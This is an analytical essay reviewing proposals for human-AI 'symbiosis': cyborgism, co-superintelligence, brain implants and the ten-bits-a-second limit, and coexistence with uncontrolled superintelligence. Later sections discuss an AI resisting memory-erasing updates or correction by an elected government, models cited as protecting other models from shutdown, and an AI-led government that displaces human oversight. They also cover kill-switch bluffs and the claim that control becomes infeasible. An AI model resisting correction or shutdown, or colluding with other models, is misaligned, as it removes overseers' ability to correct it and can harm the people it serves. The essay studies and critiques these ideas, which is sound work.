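The measure has two weaknesses. It counts options regardless of whether they are worth having, so a perfect empowerment-maximiser might keep both flights to Portland on hold for ever when the user wants one booked. It also depends on whose options the assistant counts. An assistant might clear a corridor for its user by pushing the boxes in front of somebody else's door. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated assistants in small grid worlds with more than one person and found that increasing one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's.

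### What became of cyborgism

In 2023 some alignment researchers proposed an earlier version of the same division of labour and called it cyborgism, a word coined by Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. They wanted to speed up alignment research without handing it to machines. The language models of the time wrote fluently but lost track of long tasks. Most developers wanted to fix this, but the cyborgists thought that doing so would produce dangerous agents, and wanted a person to supply the goals and long-term direction instead. Their best-known tool, Loom, showed many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user pruned the bad branches and carried on from the good ones.

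Critics raised two objections that also apply to the newer proposals. The first was that nobody knew how to tell whether the person was still in control of the combined system. The second was that the person was the slowest part of the system, so a fully automated rival would eventually overtake the combined system. One supporter accepted the second objection but thought that people could still delay this.

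The cyborgists' main premise, that language models make poor agents, went out of date as developers fixed this weakness and coding agents spread quickly. Cyborgism remained a niche practice, but its central worry, that people lose control when they treat a capable system as a black box, is now a central worry for Unger and Narayanan too.

### Co-superintelligence

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) gave the engineering view a more ambitious goal, "co-superintelligence". He argued that in most tasks people are limited much more by their learning and tools than by their biology. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, though modern brains are no better than the visitor's. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan therefore sees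 a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win.

Two Meta researchers, Weston and Foerster (2025), had already used the term in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* for a plan in which people and AI systems do AI research together, from the first ideas to the experiments. They thought this more achievable and safer than building AI that improves itself. They also wrote of "symbiosis", through which they wanted both people and AI to become more capable.

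Narayanan describes a "crane for the mind", with the machine doing the heavy lifting and a person at the controls. By Licklider's standard this is mechanically extended man, not symbiosis. That may be an advantage, since Narayanan wants people to stay in control and a crane has no goals of its own. But the word "co-superintelligence" suggests a partner, and he is arguing for a very powerful tool.

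He does not expect the controls to be easy to operate. He spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects, and warns of a "dependence spiral" in which people give AI the tasks they are worst at and then lose what little skill they had. He expects people's effort to shift from building systems to evaluating them, much as engines freed sailors from rowing but still left them to navigate.

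### Delegation sells, and general systems improve

Many customers would rather have a job done than collaborate on it. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, extends this point to a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the factories better than people do, even people assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove it, and competition then pushes every other company to do the same.

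Narayanan answers that delegation is less attractive than it looks because agents are unreliable. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might handle the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Benchmarks usually give both kinds of agent the same score. His team measured how consistent agents were, how well they handled small changes, whether they detected their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people.

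An agent that collaborates needs different qualities from one that automates. Someone writing a novel may want surprising suggestions, whereas a company that automates its invoices wants the same result every time. Narayanan therefore wants developers to train the two kinds of agent differently and build different software around them. He says the industry currently treats them alike. Unger and Narayanan add that a small but growing number of businesses have come to favor collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation.

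This is a good explanation of why companies still need people in 2026, but it gets weaker as reliability improves, which Narayanan himself hopes will happen. His more durable argument is close to Frey's point about bottlenecks, applied to software. Narayanan estimates that coding is perhaps a third of software engineering, and the rest is deciding what to build, delivering it and maintaining it. Like Frey's, this argument holds only until machines can do the other work too.

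The race between people using AI and AI acting alone has a similar gap. Better AI helps both, and people stay ahead only by adding something the system lacks. Experiments on joint performance can show whether people do this today, but not that they always will. Narayanan concedes that co-superintelligence might become impossible in some distant future.

Trivedi (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, gives a separate reason to doubt that general progress will make special designs unnecessary. Trivedi argues that developers train agents as if their environment were fixed, when people change their behaviour once an agent arrives. A purchasing agent might learn from old emails that suppliers usually give way after the second offer, only for the suppliers to stop giving way once they realise they are dealing with an agent. More capability of the same kind would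 not necessarily fix this, so Trivedi wants tests in which the other parties adapt. The argument supports building for cooperation from the start, but it doesn't show that people must remain among the parties, since agents also have to cooperate with other agents.

Finally, Narayanan argues that people should refuse some kinds of delegation even when it would be profitable. He thinks it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, whether or not the systems were aligned. He says preventing this will take policy and politics. Better agents might make collaboration the more attractive choice for a long time, but if automation becomes both cheaper and better than collaboration, engineers will have no technical fix.

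## The view that people must be physically joined to machines

Some people argue that if humans are too slow to keep up with machines, engineers should fix this by connecting the machines directly to people's brains.

### The case for a merger

Elon Musk made the argument briefly in 2018, in remarks that Zheng and Meister (2024) quote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. He said the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was to build a fast link to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". Fingers are too slow, he said, so "we have a bandwidth problem", meaning that the connection carries too little information each second. On this view, people exchange information with computers slowly, through fingers, voices and screens, while the machines keep getting faster. Unless people get a faster connection, the argument goes, they will fall too far behind to matter.

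The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described the same route in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. He expected this to be much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because engineers would only have to add to a human brain that already works.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, since only one of them can. He concluded that people should want "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and thought it had already begun, with phones and search engines. He wrote that it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

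Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The company says its long-term mission is to "bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability ...". It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes. It argues that experience arises from billions of active neurons, so an interface that reached them at scale could restore lost abilities and expand what people can create alongside AI (Live Forever Club, *Merge Labs*). Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Merge Labs* that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others.

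### From electrode to text

Today's implants mostly read attempted movements. When a paralysed person tries to bend a finger, neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement still fire, though the signal never reaches the hand. Electrodes in that area record the firing, and a program called a decoder uses the pattern to identify the movement the person was most likely attempting.

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, a 2026 trial paper, describes each step from attempted typing to corrected text. Each participant tried to type on an ordinary keyboard with fingers that did not move. A decoder turned each attempt into a probable letter, and a language model corrected the result by favouring likely sequences of words. The paper reports that as few as 30 sentences were enough to calibrate the system.

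Neuralink's device works on the same principle. A surgical robot implants it, and it sends signals out wirelessly. Users begin by trying to move a hand, and after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor. This is the closest yet to Licklider's "very tightly" coupled brains and computers, but the user is still moving a cursor, as with a mouse.

### How fast the implants are

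Two people took part in the typing trial. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) compares this accuracy to that of able-bodied typing. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that the faster participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other, who had lost the ability to speak, typed more slowly.

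Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. Several participants moved a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the range that Neuralink gives for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. Threads had pulled back from the brain of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh. After making changes, the company reported a better signal in 18 of the next 20 people. It also reported no serious harm from the device. No regulator had approved the device for general use.

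Cursor speeds are hard to compare because they depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse reached about 5 to 6 bits a second, well below Neuralink's range. The same people reached less than 0.5 with an interface that needs no surgery, so implants seem to have a large advantage over at least one non-surgical device.

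*Think Fast*, from the rival implant maker Paradromics, claims a higher rate of more than 200 bits a second on a benchmark the company designed. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, but the argument for merging depends on people communicating that fast.

### Writing into the brain

Sending information to the brain is less advanced than reading information from it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain produced sensations of touch that helped a person control a robotic arm. Doctors also use implants that respond to abnormal brain activity in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease.

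Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work on electrode arrays in the eye, every patient with one was still legally blind. The major companies behind the arrays had closed, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink's vision implant was awaiting approval in January 2026, and Musk expected its resolution to be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

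None of these devices puts a fact or a skill into anyone's head. Jiang doubts that a physical skill could be copied from one person to another all at once. A pianist's brain activity is specific to her hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so the same pattern would not suit someone with shorter fingers. Stimulation might still help that person learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write factual knowledge into the brain.

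### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's paper is the main challenge to Musk's argument. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about ten bits of information a second, whatever the person is doing. They count only differences that matter to the task. For typing, they count which key a person presses but not how hard, because pressing harder doesn't change the text.

For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. The same sum works for speech and for implants:

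| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a pace suited to an audience | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Neuralink finger typing, best result | 40 | 3 |
| Two-handed typing implant (2026) | 22 | 2 |

All three implants are slower than an expert typist, and much slower than someone talking. The participant who typed fastest in the 2026 trial could probably have written faster by dictating. Implants matter most to people who can neither type nor speak, for whom even two bits a second is a large gain.

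Zheng and Meister argue that the limit isn't in the fingers. Their evidence addresses a possible objection from supporters of merging, that the table only shows how immature the implants are. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying one means taking in 65 bits. In one record solve, studying took about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, with hardly any movement. If slow hands were the problem, studying should have been far faster than solving, but the two stages took similar amounts of time. Memory champions who study a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits a second.

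The senses take in around a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of it, and people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time. If that is right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and a faster connection to a computer would not help a person decide faster what to send. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second.

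Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, used a different test for an internal limit. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then used people's accuracy to estimate the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind. Their estimate was only 3 to 4 bits a second.

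Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's survey includes 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is only five times the typist's rate. Musk has talked of beating existing records for implants by orders of magnitude, but an implant could do that and still let its user communicate no faster than someone speaking into a microphone.

### Replies to the estimate

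The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024). But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Those are the tasks that matter for keeping up with AI, since people would not use the signals that control posture and balance to influence a superintelligence.

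In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics estimates the body's capacity to convey information. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, so describing the posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second. This overstates what a moving body conveys, because an elbow can't jump between any two positions in a tenth of a second and mostly continues its previous movement. It also measures what a body could do, not what a person chooses. Angle concludes that the mind is slow compared with the body, which is the opposite of what Musk's argument requires.

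Angle's better argument is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision conveys one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit and let a robot throw, but would miss the fun of playing. Angle has a commercial interest because he sells implants, but he is surely right that people who have lost movement want to move again, not merely to have things done for them. That justifies high-bandwidth implants as medicine, but has no bearing on whether healthy people need them to compete with machines.

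He also points out that reading a slow signal can require a fast device. A speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate, and an implant may need thousands of electrodes to find ten bits of intention in noisy brain activity. More electrodes can therefore make an implant more accurate, even if they never make its user think faster.

Jiang raises the possibility that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles, since all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Nobody has measured such a stream. If it exists, someone with an implant that read it would still need time to confirm what she meant, because she may consider several replies to a message, including some she would never send. Suppose a decoder drafts a 100-word email from her brain activity in one second. If she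 reads at 240 words a minute, checking it takes 25 seconds, compared with 50 seconds to type it at expert speed. This about doubles her speed, but a chatbot that drafted the same email would do the same without surgery.

A low rate is also less of a handicap than it sounds. Ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand actions every second, and a few words can start a lot of work if the listener already knows the context. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed user who says "Siri: sip beer" and leaves the robot to work out the arm movements. People may therefore gain more influence from machines that understand them better than from a faster connection.

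### Trials take years

Implants also develop slowly. In 2022 the US regulator refused Neuralink's first request to test on people, and trials began in 2024, according to Telegrafi's *Kompania e implanteve të trurit 'Neuralink' thotë se ka 21 pjesëmarrës*. The number of participants grew from 12 in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026. That is fast growth for brain surgery, but the participants are volunteers with severe paralysis. Healthy people would face the same operation with much less to gain.

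In a 2017 study, three people with earlier implants controlled a computer at 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. If the tests are comparable, Neuralink's best result, after nine years, is about three times the highest of those rates. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and no participant in these trials has come near that. AI systems, by contrast, went from losing track of long tasks in 2023 to producing hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by October 2026.

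Progress in AI does help implants, since better decoders and language models can make the same electrodes more useful. Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes, but its job advertisement for a *Scientist* in gene delivery describes work to support preclinical testing, the stage before trials in people. Even a sudden breakthrough would not close the gap between people and machines if the ten-bit limit holds. Zheng and Meister expect machines to operate at kilobits a second. If a link doubled a person's rate to 20 bits a second, a machine running at 1,000 bits a second would still be 50 times faster.

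### Whose aims the joined system would serve

Altman's argument about rivalry depends on a merger giving people and machines the same aims, not on bandwidth, and a connection alone doesn't give them the same aims. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. If they already want that, alignment has largely succeeded and the implant isn't what made people safe. Otherwise, the implant gives a hostile system direct access to the brain.

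Altman's own examples show the difficulty. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that the algorithms behind them optimise for whatever their creators choose. He admitted that he had become addicted to the internet. He saw all this as the early stages of the merge, and it largely served the companies' aims. A faster link to such a feed would make it harder to resist.

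Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to compete with each other, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

The best argument for physically joining people to machines is that it would keep a person involved, with a chance to notice when something goes wrong. An implant might also let her stop the machine sooner. But a person supervising a much faster system at ten bits a second can check only a tiny part of what it does and has to trust the rest.

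### Medicine passes the tests, merging does not

Restoring movement and speech is a tractable aim. Researchers can agree on whether a paralysed person has typed a sentence correctly, and they can already measure speed and errors, though they need common tests. The work can be split into smaller problems, such as making recordings steadier, stimulation finer and delays shorter. Companies, hospitals and regulators in several countries are working on these now.

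Keeping up with AI is a different aim from treating patients, and success at treatment would not necessarily achieve it. Even if everyone used the same test, bits per second would be a poor measure of whether people are keeping up, because a person could communicate faster and still have no say in what the machines do. The existing trials are for patients, and funding enhancement for healthy people raises separate questions.

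The merge does worst on the first test, which is whether two observers can agree that it has happened. In 2017 Altman looked at phones, feeds and search engines and concluded that the merge had begun a few years earlier. Hudson read his essay and was "pretty convinced" that it hadn't started. Both were considering the same technology, and better electrodes would not have settled their disagreement.

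## The view that it is about living alongside machines people cannot control

Some researchers doubt that better tools or brain implants will keep people in charge of a superintelligence. They use "symbiosis" to mean a good life alongside machines that no longer take orders from any particular person. Some of them fear that people will lose control of such machines, while others fear that a few people will keep control.

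### Preparing for the loss of control

Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, proposed a new field for people who expect the first of these. Yamakawa is an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, and the "singularity" here is the point at which superintelligence becomes the dominant influence on the world. He starts from three premises:

- Superintelligence will probably arrive, because it is becoming technically feasible and developers are hard to stop.
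- Any superintelligence that lasts will try to preserve its own software and hardware, since a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals.
- People should keep as many of their present values as they can while adapting to the first two facts.

Part of the research would try to predict how superintelligence behaves. Yamakawa suggests simulating many AI agents together to see what values they develop, and estimating at what stage machines would have no more use for people. Other projects would try to influence superintelligence, for example by building a go-between AI, modelled on the human brain, that could explain the superintelligence's intentions. The rest would prepare people, who would need a purpose in life without work and decentralised institutions that could survive the failure of one system. He also considers settlements in space, but admits that these might not help against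 a superintelligence determined to harm people.

Some of these ideas conflict. Yamakawa wants superintelligence to trust people, but he also considers a global electromagnetic-pulse weapon to use against it, and bluffing about having kill switches. He warns that such methods could destroy trust. The bluff could also fail because he published it where a superintelligence could read it.

In June 2025 Yamakawa presented the idea to the public in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025). Signatories agree that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for people, AIs and other intelligences to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. Yamakawa (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, counted more than 170 signatories after about a month. Early signatories included the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase.

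The announcement called for "equal coexistence with AI", but the detailed plan ends in government led by AI. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) lists the plan's four pillars, which Yamakawa presented in July 2025. AI systems would develop ethics favourable to people, and an "immune system" of AIs would monitor and restrain rogue ones. People and AIs would defend each other under an international treaty. Finally, groups of people whom the AIs trust would help to lead a transition from human-led to shared and then to AI-led government, and it is hard to see how people would remain equals after that.

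### Ethics that machines work out with each other

Yamakawa and Endo (2025) turned the first pillar into a research framework in *Emergent Machine Ethics*. They argue that human supervisors cannot keep pace with superintelligence, that values fixed in advance go out of date, and that nobody can control everything that happens when many advanced AIs interact. They therefore want people and AIs to form ethical norms by interacting with each other. They divide the work into three parts.

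Theorists would study which norms survive, using game theory and simulations in which many AI systems learn by trial and error in the same environment. Engineers would build a platform on which people and AIs evaluate each other's conduct and detect those who break the norms. Developers would give early AI systems human values through familiar alignment methods, such as training a system to imitate people. These methods would serve as a foundation for later development, not as a permanent means of control.

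Researchers could begin the theoretical part now. Yamakawa and Endo want to know when ethical conduct is an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few agents who try something else do worse. For example, suppose AI agents meet in pairs to share computing time. Each gains 3 points if both share, but an agent that takes the other's time and gives none gains 5. Sharing is unstable, because a lone cheat does better than everyone else. Now suppose the other agents catch a fraction *q* of cheats and fine them 4 points each. A cheat can then expect 5 − 4*q* points, which is less than 3 if the agents catch more than half of the cheats, so sharing becomes stable above that rate.

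However, the agents might fine only those who cheat other agents. An agent that cheated a person would keep its 5 points, and the norm among the machines would be just as stable. A useful simulation would therefore include some weak agents that cannot fine anyone, and test whether the strong ones treat them fairly.

Yamakawa and Endo say only that they hope AIs will arrive at the right kind of ethics, and they describe their framework as theoretical. In January 2026 a workshop in Singapore brought their approach together with formal methods, in which researchers write ethical rules precisely and check mathematically that a program follows them. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) believe it was the first international workshop to do so. The organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) raises the question of whether people can specify every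 ethical requirement in advance. They surely cannot, but a few verified prohibitions could still limit a system whose other norms emerged on their own.

### Values that people and machines change together

Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also wants the values to come from both sides, but with more human oversight. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values unchanged. They expect it to ask for rights of its own, such as privacy and continued existence. People and superintelligence would therefore have to design shared values together.

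Developers would begin while they can still control AI, and they would work on it from outside and inside at once. From outside, automated tools would look for cases in which a system's values differ from people's, find the cause and correct it, with people making the final decisions. From inside, developers would build up the system's capacity for morality in stages:

1. It gets a sense of self, which includes knowing what its own actions cause.
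2. It learns to work out what others think and want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
3. It learns to feel for others as if their experience were its own.
4. Moral intuition and then moral reasoning grow out of these abilities.

Zeng and colleagues base this sequence on mammals, whose morality, in the account they follow, grew out of care for offspring. They say neither half of the plan is enough alone. A system that understands what people think is also better at deceiving them, so it needs outside supervision. But a system that only follows outside rules may fail in situations the rules do not cover.

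They also propose principles for each side. People should respect the privacy of AIs, adapt their laws and take responsibility for what they create. AIs should be altruistic, keep people safe and accept mechanisms that constrain them. Both should respect each other's autonomy and the diversity of intelligence. Zeng and colleagues call this a very initial design, and parts of it conflict. For example, the outside tools have to inspect an AI's values closely, which it might reasonably regard as a breach of its privacy.

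It would also be difficult to tell whether co-alignment had worked. Suppose a superintelligence thinks people worry too much about surveillance, and after ten years of discussion most people agree. The two sides' values are now closer, perhaps because people learned something or perhaps because the superintelligence is very persuasive. A measure of agreement would give the same result in both cases.

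The work on empathy is easier to test. Zeng and colleagues cite early experiments in which agents with built-in empathy put others first when interests conflicted. A researcher could remove the empathy component to see whether the behaviour stops. They could also reward an agent that has the component for deceiving others, to see whether empathy restrains it.

### An AI that no single person can command

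Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (*AI and Ethics*), worries more that people will succeed in controlling AI than that they will fail. He defines an aligned AI narrowly, as one that always tries to do what its operators want. Such a system would give its operators enormous power, and the loyal drones described earlier are an example of what a dictator could do with it.

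Friederich argues that the risk of accidentally building a hostile AI is greatest during the transition and falls once engineers know how to avoid it, while the risk that somebody will misuse an obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does. Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse each year would add up to about 63 per cent over a century. Benevolent operators do not solve this, because they can change their minds or be replaced by someone worse.

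He considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. Rival operators might deter each other, as nuclear powers do, but an AI attack could be covert, unlike an unmistakable nuclear strike. A ban would be hard to define and enforce, and other countries could ignore it. A law could reserve the most powerful systems for elected leaders, but an obedient AI would help a leader who broke that law.

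Friederich therefore wants societies to build AI that serves human welfare and respects rights, but resists any individual who tries to take it over. He calls this an intergenerational social project and compares it to a university, an electricity system and a constitutional court. Universities, for example, have their own norms, such as organised scepticism, which help them resist powerful people who want particular results. The AI might also develop harmless preferences, perhaps for some kind of art or for people to live in big cities. People would freely go along with these as their side of the symbiosis.

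An AI built to refuse a would-be dictator might also refuse an elected government that wanted to correct the AI's mistakes. A parliament can cut a university's budget, and voters can amend a constitution. Friederich's AI would need a similar procedure, and would have to distinguish a lawful amendment from a coup. If it succeeded, it would be aligned with society as a whole under the definition of alignment used here, which includes what people value. Friederich acknowledges that people who use "alignment" broadly could describe his proposal that way.

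He also proposes that liberal democracies build this AI, preferably before other countries do, and then offer access to countries that adopt democratic norms and human rights. He recognises that racing to build it makes a fatal accident more likely, and he later came to think that development might have to slow radically.

Researchers can already test for the behaviour he wants. They could tell a model that its operator needs help to cancel an election, then tell it that a court has authorised a change to its instructions. The model would pass if it refused to help cancel the election and accepted the change, even when a dishonest operator disguised one as the other.

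### Long personal bonds

In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) bases the relationship on identity. He argues that an AI controlled by force has no reason to stay loyal once the force weakens. Parents look after a helpless infant because they regard its welfare as part of their own, and he wants AIs to have a similar tie to people.

Hendrycks treats identity as a pattern of information, such as memories, relationships and skills, that other people and machines can carry to some degree. An AI with the pattern *u* would try to maximise

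*S*ᵤ = Σᵢ *c*ᵤ(*i*) · *w*(*i*)

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of person or machine *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is its connectedness, the share of the AI's pattern that it carries. If the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, then

*c*ᵤ(*i*) = (1 / *H*(*u*)) × Σ *H*(*X*) / *n*(*X*)

Here *H*(*u*) is the amount of information in the whole pattern, and *H*(*X*) is the amount in one piece. The sum covers every piece that *i* shares with the AI's pattern. *n*(*X*) is the number of active carriers of a piece, and these carriers split the credit for it.

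Suppose an AI's pattern contains 100 bits. A million other systems also have 60 of them, which are general knowledge and don't connect the AI to anyone in particular. The other 40 are memories of ten years' work with a woman called Ana, which only she and the AI have. The two split the credit for these, 20 bits each, so Ana's connectedness is 0.2. If her wellbeing rises by 10 points, the AI's score rises by 2.

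If the company copies those memories into 998 other models, a thousand carriers share the credit and Ana's connectedness falls to 0.0004. This is why Hendrycks considers personalisation and privacy safety measures, and thinks a single model with the same shallow relationship to hundreds of millions of users is dangerous.

However, the formula has the awkward consequence that the AI can score higher if Ana dies. Suppose the AI's wellbeing is 10 and Ana's is 5. Together they add 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 to the AI's score. If Ana dies, the AI becomes the only carrier of the memories. Its own connectedness rises to 0.4 and the score to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the AI does better without her unless grief reduces its wellbeing below 7.5. Her death would lower the score if enough of the AI's pattern existed only in her. For example, if she alone carried half of the private material, the score would fall from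 2.5 to 2. But an AI with a good memory would record most of what they did together. Hendrycks calls his formulas a starting point and accepts that there may be better ones.

The bond could also be bad for other people. Hendrycks defends a parent who saves her own child from a fire instead of two strangers. An AI that reasoned the same way would favour Ana over strangers, including those who could not afford their own AI. He answers that AIs would also become part of communities, and that anyone in public office should serve the community's shared pattern rather than a private bond.

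Another drawback is that such an AI would resist some corrections. Hendrycks argues that it would accept most shutdowns, because other carriers of its pattern would continue, but he expects it to resist an update that erased its memories or changed its character. Its developers would want to make such an update if the AI had become attached to a criminal.

Researchers could test the central claim with copies of one existing model. They would give some copies a long private history with a user and others the same facts about the user in a file. Then they would offer every copy a reward for acting against that user. If the shared history made no difference, that would cast serious doubt on Hendrycks's mechanism.

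### Why a much stronger party would keep its side

A stronger party might keep a bargain because it cares about the weaker one, because it would suffer for breaking the bargain, or because it needs something in return.

Caring would be enough, but producing it reliably is a large part of the alignment problem. A reader made this objection in the discussion under *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, arguing that people must solve alignment or control before they can coexist equally with superintelligence. Another reader defended Yamakawa, saying that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and that coexistence need not be equal. According to this reader, the manifesto is meant to help in futures where control fails and superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile. Those futures are worth preparing for, but the announcement does call for equal coexistence,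 so the first reader had not misread it.

Other AIs might punish an AI that broke its word. The immune system Yamakawa describes depends on this, and Hendrycks gives two versions of the idea. In the first, many AIs have bonds with particular people, so an attack on humanity would threaten part of each AI's identity, and they would stop it together. In the second, an AI that discarded people once they became weak would get a bad reputation, because other AIs would expect the same treatment when newer models overtook them.

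Reputation protects people only if AIs regard them as partners. When European powers agreed among themselves how to divide up Africa in the nineteenth century, a government could keep its word to its rivals while breaking treaties with African rulers. AIs might similarly keep their agreements with each other while treating people ruthlessly. Hendrycks himself cites evidence that today's models favour systems that resemble them and act to protect other models from shutdown. He also concedes that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

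His longer-term answer is a "continuation commons", a shared fund of computing power and archives that each generation would use to preserve or restore earlier minds, both human and artificial. A powerful AI would support it because it might one day need restoring itself, much as workers support pensioners because they expect to grow old. Later generations could also refuse to restore anyone who had destroyed others. But an AI that was confident of keeping its power would have little reason to contribute. Restoring a dead person from records is also impossible with present technology.

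None of these authors promises success. Zeng and colleagues write that harmony would not be guaranteed, though they think shared values would give superintelligence good reasons for it. David Duvenaud, who helped bring researchers together to discuss life after human-level AI, is more doubtful. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), he said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path by which human interests would be respected in such a world.

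### What people could offer

Superintelligence might also keep the bargain because it needs people. Yamakawa suggests that people could supply labour, culture from which AIs could develop their ethics, and data like the human games from which AlphaGo first learned to play Go. But such data can quickly lose its value. The year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a successor learned to play better without any human games.

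When asked at the July 2025 meeting what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa replied, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, that biological societies have become robust over long periods and have plenty of redundancy. AIs have no such history, he said, and could use these societies as a reference. A superintelligence might well want to study them, but it could finish doing so, and it could learn much of the same from forests and bacteria.

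Another participant hoped that AIs would respect the complexity of life, which took four billion years to evolve. The panel thought this might help, but that no one could be sure until highly capable AIs existed. AIs could also respect life even if few people remained, just as people can respect dinosaurs that are extinct.

Hendrycks compares people and AIs to coral and the algae that live in it. The coral provides a stable habitat and the algae provide energy. Similarly, people would provide lived experience, and AIs would provide memory and speed. But even the partnership between coral and algae depends on the right conditions. When the water is too warm, corals expel their algae and often die.

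People probably have little that a superintelligence would need permanently. Yamakawa accepts this, according to the reader who defended the manifesto. The arrangement would then have to depend on what the machines value, which developers can influence only before they lose control of them.

### Whether planning for lost control makes it more likely

Yamakawa presented his research in 2024 as a precaution, like lifeboats, which don't make a ship more likely to sink. He wrote that the results might prove unnecessary if superintelligence took more than a century to arrive, if humanity stopped its development, or if somebody found a way to control it. The call for papers for a 2025 workshop, *[CFP] PSS 2025* (2024), also described efforts to control and align AI as "crucial".

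By December 2025 the argument had changed. Yamakawa and Endo argued that control becomes infeasible with superintelligence, and that AI safety research should move from control to symbiosis. If funders believed this, they might stop funding work on control that could still succeed. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of controlling its systems could also use the argument as an excuse.

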